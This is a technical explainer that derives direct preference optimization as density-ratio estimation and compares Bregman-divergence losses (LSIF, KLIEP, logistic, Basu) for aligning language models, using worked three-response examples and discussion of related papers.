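# Preference learning as density-ratio estimation: Bregman-divergence objectives for aligning language models

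## Background: preference pairs, the reference policy and margin losses

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Preference learning normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates complete written answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to judge between two answers than to write an expert one.

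The older way to use such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips both steps and trains the language model on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss. In their test on summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF with its usual algorithm, PPO. Lambert recalls in lecture slides that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked, after which variants multiplied. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, still describes DPO as simple and light on computation, though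 iterative versions now do better on academic benchmarks.

DPO's loss can also be read as a way of estimating a density ratio, which is the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Statisticians have a family of estimators for such ratios. Deriving DPO step by step shows where the ratio appears and helps explain why someone would use these estimators for language models.

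### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model being trained is the policy, π_θ(y|x), with adjustable weights θ. The reference policy, π_ref(y|x), is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. Each item of preference data is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. In the simplest setup, both responses come from the reference policy. In practice, people reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the winning responses, so that the reference policy at least resembles the source of the data.

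To get from labels to anything numerical, one needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still describes as the common choice. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x,y), a single number for how good it is, and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

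Put another way, the odds that y₁ beats y₂ are exp(r(x,y₁)) to exp(r(x,y₂)).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and exp(r) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A then beats B with probability 4/(4+2) = 2/3, A beats C with probability 4/5, and B beats C with probability 2/3.

The Bradley-Terry assumption limits which preferences rewards can fit. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so under Bradley-Terry they must be 4 to 1 for A over C. If raters preferred A to C only 60% of the time, or preferred C, no choice of rewards would fit all three pairs. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) object to DPO mainly because more data need not bring the policy any closer to what people want when preferences do not follow the model.

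Even when the model holds, comparisons within a prompt determine rewards only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. For example, doubling all three values of exp(r), to 8, 4 and 2, leaves every preference probability unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless for training a policy.

### The reward objective and its solution

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. Maximizing it outright would put all the probability on the single best response. With a learned reward, it would also drive the policy towards responses unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

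maximize over π: E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving π away from π_ref.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

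π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the normalizer, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so the optimal policy is π*, which is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high reward. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the constant that the labels do not determine does not affect π*.

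For the three responses the solution looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| exp(r) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Its ratio to the reference, β = 1 | 1.714 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Its ratio to the reference, β = 0.5 | 2.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy scores 0.847 on the objective. The reference policy scores 0.693, and a policy that always chooses A scores only 0.288 because the penalty cancels most of the reward. Halving β squares the relative weights, from 4 : 2 : 1 to 16 : 4 : 1. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on A, and as β grows without limit, it returns to the reference.

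Dividing the solution by π_ref gives

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The left side is a density ratio. Knowing the reward gives this ratio up to one factor, Z(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. With three responses, Z is easy to compute (7/3 at β = 1). For a language model, Z is a sum over every string the model could produce, which nobody can compute exactly.

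### From the solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is an expression for the preference probability in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy alone. Now put the trainable policy π_θ where π* stood, and define the margin of a pair as

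m = β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The margin measures how much further the policy has raised the winner than the loser, relative to where both started. Under Bradley-Terry the policy's implied probability for the observed label is σ(m). Maximum likelihood then asks for the policy that minimizes the average over the dataset of

−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

That is the DPO loss. Computing it takes the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, with no sampling.

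Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. At the optimum of the example, the margins are log 2 for A over B, log 4 for A over C and log 2 for B over C. These margins must match the log-odds of the labels, so they are the same at β = 0.5 as at β = 1, and only the policy that produces them changes. The loss stays well above zero even at the optimum. For A and B, the minimum average loss is 0.637, because a third of the labels favour B.

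Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in terms of the policy does not restrict which rewards DPO can express, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Among all reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a probability distribution.

Missing comparisons are a more serious problem. Suppose the data compare only A with B. At β = 1 the optimal policy fits perfectly, but so does a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, since A is still twice as likely as B and the loss does not depend on C's probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a case with infinitely many minimizers, and proves that the loss it proposes has a unique solution when the data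 cover the same responses as the reference policy. No real dataset comes close to that coverage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls generalization the central risk because a direct loss can push the policy into regions the preference data do not cover.

### Other functions of the same margin

Nothing in the definition of m requires the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from the remark that predicting which response won is binary classification, and that classification has many standard losses. Take any convex function f that slopes downwards at zero, apply it to the margin, and the average of f(m) is a usable training loss. Three members of this family already had names:

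- DPO, the logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−m))
- IPO, the squared loss: (m − 1)²
- SLiC, the hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

All three are margin losses, meaning that a pair enters the loss only through its margin m. The last, the hinge loss, was originally defined differently. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, without a reference policy, and adds a separate term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuning targets. The version in m comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which divides the model's probabilities by those of the reference policy. This version is related to DPO as a support vector machine is to logistic regression.

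Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because they worried that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy can stop working. If one response always beats another, Bradley-Terry can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is. Small samples can cause the same problem even when the true preference is uncertain. In the running example, A beats C four times in five, yet three independent labels will all favor A with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If those are the only labels, the logistic loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum. In a toy experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO drove the policy to near certainty at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that RLHF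 is less prone to this problem because in practice its reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards.

The squared loss pulls m towards 1 and penalizes overshooting. In the notation of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the gap between the log-ratios goes to 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight on the KL penalty, so β in the formula above equals 2τ. Using this loss also changes the target policy. IPO's reward for a response is the average probability that it beats a response drawn from the data. If the three pairs in the example come up equally often, the squared loss at β = 1 settles at roughly 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 for A, B and C, much flatter than the 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 that DPO recovers.

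Tang and colleagues expanded the losses around m = 0, where training begins, and found that the smooth ones all behave there like the squared loss with a rescaled β. The logistic loss at β matches the squared loss at β/2, so part of the apparent difference between methods comes from how β is scaled. They then trained summarization models with six losses over a wide range of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As the policies moved away from the reference, quality first rose and then fell. The best quality was similar for every loss, though the squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others near 10. In a second comparison, with the language model PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well. This evidence comes from a single task, but it is a good reason to tune β for the old loss before crediting an improvement to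 a new function of m.

Tang and colleagues chose their losses from the classification literature, where the aim is to predict the winner correctly. The derivation of DPO suggests a different source of losses, because the goal there is to estimate the size of π*/π_ref from the data, not just the order of two responses. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, observe that the probability ratios between responses determine the optimal policy without a reward model or Z(x). They keep the preference pairs and replace the logistic loss with losses derived from a Bregman divergence, a measure of error that any strictly convex function defines. Higuchi and Suzuki also start from the ratio, but drop both the pairs and the Bradley-Terry model. Both papers study what follows from using estimators built for ratios if the target of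 preference training is a ratio.

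## Estimating a density ratio by minimizing a Bregman divergence

Statisticians used density ratios well before anyone trained a language model on preferences, usually to correct for covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) explain in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that maximum likelihood is then no longer guaranteed to reach the right answer with enough data. Weighting each training example by the ratio of the test density to the training density restores the guarantee. They call this ratio the importance, a term that appears in the names of the estimators below. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, also use it to find outliers, since the ratio between the densities of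 regular data and a new batch is close to one at ordinary points and far from one at outliers.

In both uses, we have samples from two distributions but no formula for either distribution. Let p_nu be the numerator distribution, p_de the denominator distribution, and r*(x) = p_nu(x)/p_de(x) the true ratio. The task is to find a function r(x) close to r*(x) using only the samples.

### Why not divide two estimated densities

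The obvious method, estimating each density and dividing, works badly. The main reason, given by Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, is that dividing by an estimate can magnify its error. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.01 under both distributions and the denominator is estimated at 0.005, an error of half a percentage point doubles the ratio. Densities are also hard to estimate when x has many dimensions, as Kanamori and colleagues note, unless one knows a good parametric form.

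Estimating both densities also means solving a bigger problem than necessary. Suppose three outcomes have numerator probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and denominator probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so that the true ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2. A second pair of distributions, (0.3, 0.65, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.65, 0.25), has the same ratios, so estimating the ratio does not require knowing which pair produced the data.

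### The divergence and its expansion

Fitting r to r* is like regression, except that the data don't include values of r*. We therefore need a measure of error that can be computed without knowing r*, such as a Bregman divergence.

Let h be a differentiable, strictly convex function, the generator. The pointwise Bregman divergence from the true value t* to the estimate t is

B_h(t* ‖ t) = h(t*) − h(t) − h′(t)(t* − t).

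The last two terms are what one gets by drawing the tangent to h at t and reading off its height at t*. A strictly convex function lies above its tangents everywhere except at the point of contact, so the gap is positive unless t = t*. Adding a straight line to h moves the curve and the tangent together and leaves the gap unchanged. The divergence is generally not symmetric, so it matters that the tangent touches at the estimate. To compare whole functions, average the gap over the denominator distribution:

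D_h(r* ‖ r) = E_de[h(r*) − h(r) − h′(r)(r* − r)].

Multiplying out the last product and collecting terms gives

D_h(r* ‖ r) = E_de[h(r*)] + E_de[h′(r) r − h(r)] − E_de[h′(r) r*].

The true ratio still appears twice. In the first term it does no harm, because E_de[h(r*)] does not depend on r and is a constant as far as fitting goes. The last term is a sum over x of p_de(x) · h′(r(x)) · p_nu(x)/p_de(x). The two factors of p_de cancel, and what remains is an ordinary average over the numerator distribution. So minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing

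L_h(r) = E_de[h′(r) r − h(r)] − E_nu[h′(r)].

We can now replace each expectation with an average over the matching sample. The cancellation works because, apart from the constant, r* appears in the divergence only as a multiplier of h′(r). The absolute error |r* − r| does not have this form, so we cannot estimate it this way. Kanamori and colleagues used the cancellation for squared error, and Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori then showed that it holds for every generator.

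In the three-outcome example, suppose the estimate is r = (2, 1, 0.5) and the generator is h(t) = (t − 1)², for which B_h is the squared error (t* − t)². Using the true ratios (3, 1, 0.2), the average error is 0.2 × 1² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.245. The loss that doesn't require the true ratios, with constants dropped, is E_de[r²] − 2E_nu[r] = 1.225 − 3.1 = −1.875. Its minimum, reached at the true ratios, is −2.12, which is lower by the same 0.245. Someone with only the two samples can estimate the −1.875 but not the −2.12, so they can tell which of two estimates is better but not how far either is from the truth.

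### Four generators

The choice of h determines the loss. The table lists the generators h used later, with constants omitted. The loss is the average of the third column under the denominator density minus the average of the fourth column under the numerator density.

| Estimator | h(t) | Denominator term | Numerator term |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | (t − 1)² | r² | 2r |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | r | log r |
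| Logistic | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | log(1 + r) | log(r/(1 + r)) |
| Basu, λ > 0 | (t^(1+λ) − t)/λ | r^(1+λ) | (1 + 1/λ) r^λ |

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) is the squared-error case. Kanamori and colleagues multiplied the loss by ½, which does not change where its minimum lies. They modelled r as a weighted sum of fixed, non-negative basis functions, so the loss is quadratic in the weights. Without the requirement that the weights be non-negative, fitting only requires solving a system of linear equations, and any negative outputs are then set to zero. The leave-one-out cross-validation score also has a formula, so tuning takes little computation. In their experiments this version, called uLSIF, was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster.

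KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, began from a different argument. If r is correct, then r(x)p_de(x) is the numerator density. One can therefore choose r to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p_nu to r·p_de, which amounts to maximizing E_nu[log r] subject to E_de[r] = 1, the condition that r·p_de adds up to one. The generator t log t − t has h′(t) = log t and h′(t)t − h(t) = t, so the Bregman loss is E_de[r] − E_nu[log r]. A cost has replaced the constraint, and people also call this unconstrained form UKL, for unnormalized Kullback-Leibler. The replacement costs little. If r is multiplied by a constant c, the loss becomes c·E_de[r] − log c − E_nu[log r], which is smallest at c = 1/E_de[r]. A model that can freely rescale its output therefore satisfies the constraint at the minimum anyway. (The estimate in the example does not: its average over the denominator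 is 0.95.)

In the most familiar case, the logistic one, one trains a classifier to tell apart equal numbers of numerator and denominator samples. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that x came from the numerator is r*(x)/(1 + r*(x)), so the odds are the density ratio. With unequal samples, one multiplies the odds by n_de/n_nu. The generator in the table gives E_de[log(1 + r)] + E_nu[log(1 + 1/r)], which is the log loss of a classifier whose predicted probability is r/(1 + r). The link between classifying and estimating ratios extends beyond the log loss. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) reviews Menon and Ong's result that a Bregman error in a class probability corresponds to a Bregman error, with a different generator, in the ratio computed from it. DPO is a logistic loss of this kind, with the two possible orderings of a preference pair in place of the two distributions.

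Logistic regression has the lowest asymptotic variance in a broad class of estimators if its model is correctly specified, a result Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori credit to Qin (1998). They add that real models are usually misspecified, and that KLIEP is then preferable.

Basu's power divergence, with generator t(t^λ − 1)/λ, interpolates between KLIEP and LSIF as λ goes from 0 to 1. As λ goes to zero, (t^λ − 1)/λ goes to log t, so the generator goes to t log t and the divergence becomes that of KLIEP. At λ = 1 the generator is t² − t, which differs from (t − 1)² by an affine function and so defines the same divergence, that of LSIF. Values above 1 extend the family beyond LSIF. Basu and colleagues published the divergence in 1998 for robust density estimation, and Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori used it to estimate density ratios. For the linear models they use, the problem is convex for λ up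 to 1 but not for larger λ.

### What the choice of generator affects

With unlimited data and a model that can represent r*, every generator h gives the same minimizer, r*. If r can take any value at each outcome independently, setting the derivative of the loss at one outcome to zero gives h″(r)·(p_de r − p_nu) = 0. Since h″ is positive, r = p_nu/p_de.

Different generators lead to different estimates when the model cannot represent the true ratio exactly. The table below gives the score of the estimate (2, 1, 0.5) under four generators. Its last row gives the best estimate under each generator if the model could only produce multiples of (4, 2, 1), none of which equals the true ratio, (3, 1, 0.2).

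| | Logistic | KLIEP | LSIF | Basu, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the truth | 0.055 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.727 |
| Share due to the largest ratio | 24% | 43% | 82% | 96% |
| Best multiple of (4, 2, 1) | 1.86, 0.93, 0.47 | 2.11, 1.05, 0.53 | 2.53, 1.27, 0.63 | 2.78, 1.39, 0.69 |

The shares can be compared across columns and differ a lot, but the totals can't be compared, because doubling h doubles the divergence without changing the estimator. When r is close to r*, the divergence is roughly ½h″(r)(r* − r)². For LSIF, h″ is constant, so an error of a given size has the same weight at every ratio. For KLIEP it is 1/r and for the logistic generator 1/(r(1 + r)), so errors at large ratios get less weight. For Basu's generator at λ = 2 it is 3r, so the fit depends almost entirely on the largest ratio. In the last row, the generators that give large ratios more weight produce fits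 closer to 3 at the first outcome and further from 0.2 at the third.

Compared with KLIEP, the condition for a minimum under Basu's divergence multiplies each sample's contribution by r(x)^λ. Sugiyama and colleagues present this weighting as a form of robustness, because it reduces the influence of numerator samples that are unexpected under the model, meaning those at points where the model puts the ratio well below 1.

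This is desirable only if the odd samples are errors. In a one-dimensional test with 300 samples from each distribution, the true ratio had a high peak at 0 and a lower one near 1.2. As λ rose from 0 to 3, the estimates fit the high peak but captured less and less of the lower one, which is a mistake unless the lower peak comes from contamination.

A second experiment treated that peak as contamination and raised its share of the numerator sample from zero to 30%. KLIEP did better when outliers were few, but its error grew quickly as they became more common, while uLSIF's grew slowly. Both were scored on clean data with KLIEP's own divergence, so KLIEP's lead at low contamination is expected and uLSIF's resistance to outliers is more informative. uLSIF's results also varied much more between runs, because down-weighting samples leaves fewer to learn from. There was no general rule for setting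 λ, but Sugiyama and colleagues suggest cross-validation, scored with one fixed divergence such as squared error.

### When the estimates fail

All of this assumes that p_de is positive wherever p_nu is. If an outcome can occur only under the numerator distribution, the ratio there is infinite. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, expect the supports of preferred and dispreferred responses to differ in this way. They avoid the problem by using a relative density ratio, which has an upper bound because its denominator is a mixture of both distributions.

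But estimating the ratio becomes difficult well before the supports separate. For example, if the numerator and denominator are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 10 and 0, the log of the true ratio is 10(x − 5). A wrong estimate whose log is 5(x − 5) gives the same classifier, with a boundary at x = 5 and an error rate of about one point in 3.5 million. At x = 10, however, the true ratio is e^50 and the estimate is e^25, which is too low by a factor of about 70 billion.

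A thousand samples from each distribution will almost certainly fall on opposite sides of 5. The logistic loss then keeps falling towards zero as the slope grows, so the data can't identify the correct slope of 10. Rhodes and colleagues named this kind of problem the density chasm in 2020. One way to address it is to write the ratio as a product. With nine more normal distributions centred on the integers from 1 to 9, each neighbouring pair overlaps heavily, and multiplying the ten neighbouring ratios gives the original ratio. This requires samples from the intermediate distributions, and errors in the factors also multiply.

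A flexible model can run into a similar problem even when the two distributions overlap. Kato and Teshima (2020) call it train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. When x is continuous or has many dimensions, the two samples normally have no point in common, so a neural network can set r to zero at every denominator sample and make it arbitrarily large at every numerator sample. LSIF's empirical loss, the average of r² over the denominator samples minus the average of 2r over the numerator samples, then goes to minus infinity, as does KLIEP's. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but it approaches zero only as r goes to infinity at the numerator samples, so the lower bound does not prevent the problem.

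The problem follows from the formula r = p_nu/p_de above. If r can take any value at each point, applying the formula to sample frequencies gives the quotient of two estimated densities, which is the method that direct estimation was meant to replace. The benefit of direct estimation comes from restricting r so that nearby points share an estimate. Early work used linear models or small networks, which were not flexible enough to fit the two samples separately. A large language model is flexible enough to do so, and long responses rarely repeat.

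Putting a cap on r does not cure this, because the model then sits at the cap on every numerator sample. Kato and Teshima's alternative uses a fact about the true distributions. Suppose r* never exceeds some bound R, and choose a constant C smaller than 1/R. Then p_de(x) − C·p_nu(x) is never negative. In the three-outcome example R is 3, and C = 0.3 leaves 0.02, 0.21 and 0.47. It follows that E_de[r²] − C·E_nu[r²] cannot be negative either, whatever r is. Sample averages can break this rule, and they do when the model is large on the numerator sample and close to zero on the other. So rewrite the LSIF loss as

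{E_de[r²] − C·E_nu[r²]} − E_nu[2r − C·r²]

and replace the part in braces by zero whenever its sample version is negative. The remaining part cannot go below −1/C, because 2r − C·r² peaks at r = 1/C. The loss now has a floor, and the same construction works for the other generators.

The floor does not rule out the bad solution, because a network that can output 1/C at every numerator sample and small values at every denominator sample would still reach it. Kato and Teshima's error bound therefore assumes networks with bounded weights. In training, they also recommend reversing the gradient whenever the part in braces turns negative, although their theoretical guarantee does not cover this step.

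The correction clearly helped in their image experiments. The task was to recognize one class of picture as normal and all others as outliers, scored by AUROC, the probability that a random normal picture ranks above a random outlier. On the five CIFAR-10 classes in their main table, an uncorrected LSIF network scored between 0.745 and 0.768, and the same architecture with the correction scored between 0.820 and 0.957. On handwritten digits, the uncorrected network was already almost perfect, which left little room for improvement.

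The results are weaker in a test where the true ratio is known. Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 samples from each of two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, and varied the number of coordinates. With 10 coordinates, the mean squared error was 2.38 for the kernel-based uLSIF, 1.27 for the uncorrected network and 0.83 for the corrected network at its best setting. With 100, the errors were 1.72, 4.85 and 1.63. The true ratio in this test is exp(x₁ − ½), and guessing 1 everywhere gives a mean squared error of e − 1, or about 1.72, over the denominator distribution. Assuming they averaged the error over that distribution, as their theory does, uLSIF did about as well as this constant guess in 100 dimensions, and the corrected network did only slightly better. The correction also assumes that the ratio has an upper bound, which this one does not. In 100 dimensions,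 the worst value they tried for the correction's constant gave an error of 11.56, more than twice that of the uncorrected network, although they write that the constant does not need precise tuning.

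## Matching ratios on preference pairs

Density-ratio estimation needs two samples. In Bregman preference optimization (BPO), Kim and colleagues use the preference dataset, which lists a winning and a losing response for each prompt, as the first sample and create the second by swapping the winner and loser in each pair. Every generator h then gives a loss for training a policy on ordinary preference pairs, and the logistic generator gives DPO.

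### From preference odds to the optimal policy

The optimal policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). If we divide this expression for one response by the same expression for another response to the prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β).

Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) is the odds that y₁ beats y₂. The rewards therefore disappear too:

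π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) × [P(y₁ beats y₂)/P(y₂ beats y₁)]^(1/β).

The right side contains only the reference policy, which we have, and the preference odds, which the data carry information about.

In the running example, A beats B with probability 2/3, so the odds are 2, and the reference policy makes A and B equally likely. At β = 0.5 the formula gives a ratio of 1 × 2² = 4, which matches the ratio of the optimal probabilities found earlier, 0.762 and 0.190. If the reference policy had made B twice as likely as A, the ratio would have been 2.

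These ratios determine the whole policy because its probabilities must add up to one. At β = 0.5, the ratios between A, B and C are 16 : 4 : 1, so the probabilities are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The same calculation works for any number of responses if comparisons link them all, directly or through a chain. Kim and colleagues take this fact from work on generative models of discrete data, where such a ratio is called a concrete score. A policy with the right ratios is the optimal policy, so estimating the ratios is enough.

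### Swapping the labels

For a pair labelled y_w over y_l, define the data ratio and the model ratio as

R_data = P(y_l beats y_w) / P(y_w beats y_l),

R_θ = [π_θ(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x) / (π_θ(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x))]^β = exp(−m).

The data ratio is the odds that a new judgment would reverse the label, and the model ratio is the policy's estimate of those odds. The data ratio is 1/2 for the label "A over B" and 2 for "B over A". The model ratio starts at 1 for every pair because every margin starts at zero. The policy is optimal when the two ratios are equal everywhere, by the formula above.

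The Bregman divergence between them, averaged over labelled pairs, is

D_h(R_data ‖ R_θ) = E[h(R_data) − h(R_θ) − h′(R_θ)(R_data − R_θ)].

The first term is constant, so the unknown data ratio remains in only one term, E[h′(R_θ) R_data]. Most pairs in a real dataset have a single label, which provides very little information about the odds of a reversal.

To get rid of this term, take two responses y₁ and y₂, let q be the probability that y₁ wins, and let R be the model ratio when it does. When y₂ wins instead, the numerator and denominator of the model ratio change places, so its value is 1/R. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

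q · h′(R) · (1 − q)/q + (1 − q) · h′(1/R) · q/(1 − q) = (1 − q) h′(R) + q h′(1/R).

The right side is also the average of h′(1/R_θ) over the labels. With probability q the label is "y₁ over y₂" and 1/R_θ equals 1/R, and otherwise 1/R_θ equals R. The unknown term is therefore E[h′(1/R_θ)], which we can estimate from the dataset. The BPO loss is

L_h = E[h′(R_θ)R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ)].

The loss differs from the divergence only by a constant. In density-ratio estimation terms, the labelled pairs are the denominator sample, and the same pairs with their labels swapped are the numerator sample. Computing the loss requires the same four log-probabilities as DPO.

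Half the logistic generator, h(t) = ½[t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t)], recovers DPO. Its derivative is ½ log(t/(1 + t)), so the first two terms of the loss come to ½ log(1 + R_θ). The third term is −½ log(1/(1 + R_θ)), which also equals ½ log(1 + R_θ). The three terms sum to log(1 + R_θ) = log(1 + exp(−m)), the DPO loss.

With constants omitted, the KLIEP generator gives R_θ + log R_θ and the LSIF generator gives R_θ² − 2/R_θ. We can check the latter on A and B. If ρ is the model ratio for "A over B", the expected loss is

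⅔(ρ² − 2/ρ) + ⅓(1/ρ² − 2ρ).

This is −1 at the start of training, where ρ = 1, and reaches its minimum of −1.5 at ρ = ½, the true data ratio. The drop of 0.5 equals the squared error at the start, ⅔(½ − 1)² + ⅓(2 − 1)².

Every BPO loss is a margin loss because R_θ = exp(−m), but many margin losses are not BPO losses. If the data compare only A with B, every BPO loss is minimized when m equals the log-odds, log 2 ≈ 0.693, whereas the squared loss of IPO is minimized at m = 1/3 and the hinge loss at m = 1.

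### What the guarantee assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that, for every h, the policy that minimizes the divergence is DPO's optimal policy. Their theorem states only that the model needs sufficient capacity, but the proof also requires that the data cover the responses and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Their coverage assumption is that any two responses can be compared and either can win. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) similarly assumes that the winners and losers in the dataset cover all possible responses, which makes preference optimization equivalent to matching a target distribution. The requirement that either response can win matters more for some generators than for others. If a pair has only one label, a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately can drive R_θ to zero. The KLIEP and LSIF losses then go to minus infinity, which is Kato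 and Teshima's train-loss hacking again, while DPO's loss only falls to zero.

Any policy's model ratios multiply along a chain of comparisons, as Bradley-Terry odds do, so the ratio for A over C equals the ratio for A over B times the ratio for B over C. If the data ratios do not multiply this way, no policy can match them all, whatever its capacity, and the generator determines which errors the objective penalizes less.

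For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, C beats B 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. There is no cycle here, since C beats both of the others. But under Bradley-Terry the first two figures would imply that A beats C about 79% of the time. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1, unlimited labels and equally common pairs, the fitted policies are:

| Generator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
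| Logistic (DPO) | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| KLIEP | 0.480 | 0.108 | 0.411 |
| LSIF | 0.592 | 0.087 | 0.321 |

DPO makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A wins 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 of its two comparisons on average, and C wins 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so DPO makes them equally likely. LSIF squares the error in the ratio itself, and the largest data ratio is 9, for the rare labels that put B over A. To approach 9, the policy has to make A much more likely than B, which worsens its fit to the comparison between A and C. LSIF therefore makes A nearly twice as likely as C, although most raters prefer C to A. If C beat A 62% of the time instead of 60%, DPO would rank C first and LSIF would still rank A first.

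No reward function fits these preferences, so no optimal policy in the original sense exists for any of the losses to recover. Higuchi and Suzuki's objection that more data need not bring DPO closer to what people want applies to BPO with any generator.

A policy too limited to represent the right ratios involves the same compromise. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the form of the loss affects the resulting policy. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason to try other generators.

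### f-DPO changes the regularizer

Other researchers had already generalized DPO using f-divergences. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions p and q are by averaging a convex function of their ratio, D_f(p ‖ q) = E_q[f(p/q)], with f(1) = 0. BPO instead uses a Bregman divergence to compare the true ratio with an estimate.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with β D_f(π ‖ π_ref). Their method is called f-DPO. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty back. They wanted alternatives because of evidence that training with the usual penalty makes a model's responses less varied. The optimal policy becomes

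π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and the number λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β f′(π*/π_ref) + λ(x). The unknown λ(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from another, just as β log Z(x) did for DPO. The loss is

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)),

where u_w and u_l are the policy-to-reference ratios of the winner and the loser. A pair generally enters this loss through both ratios separately, so it is not a margin loss.

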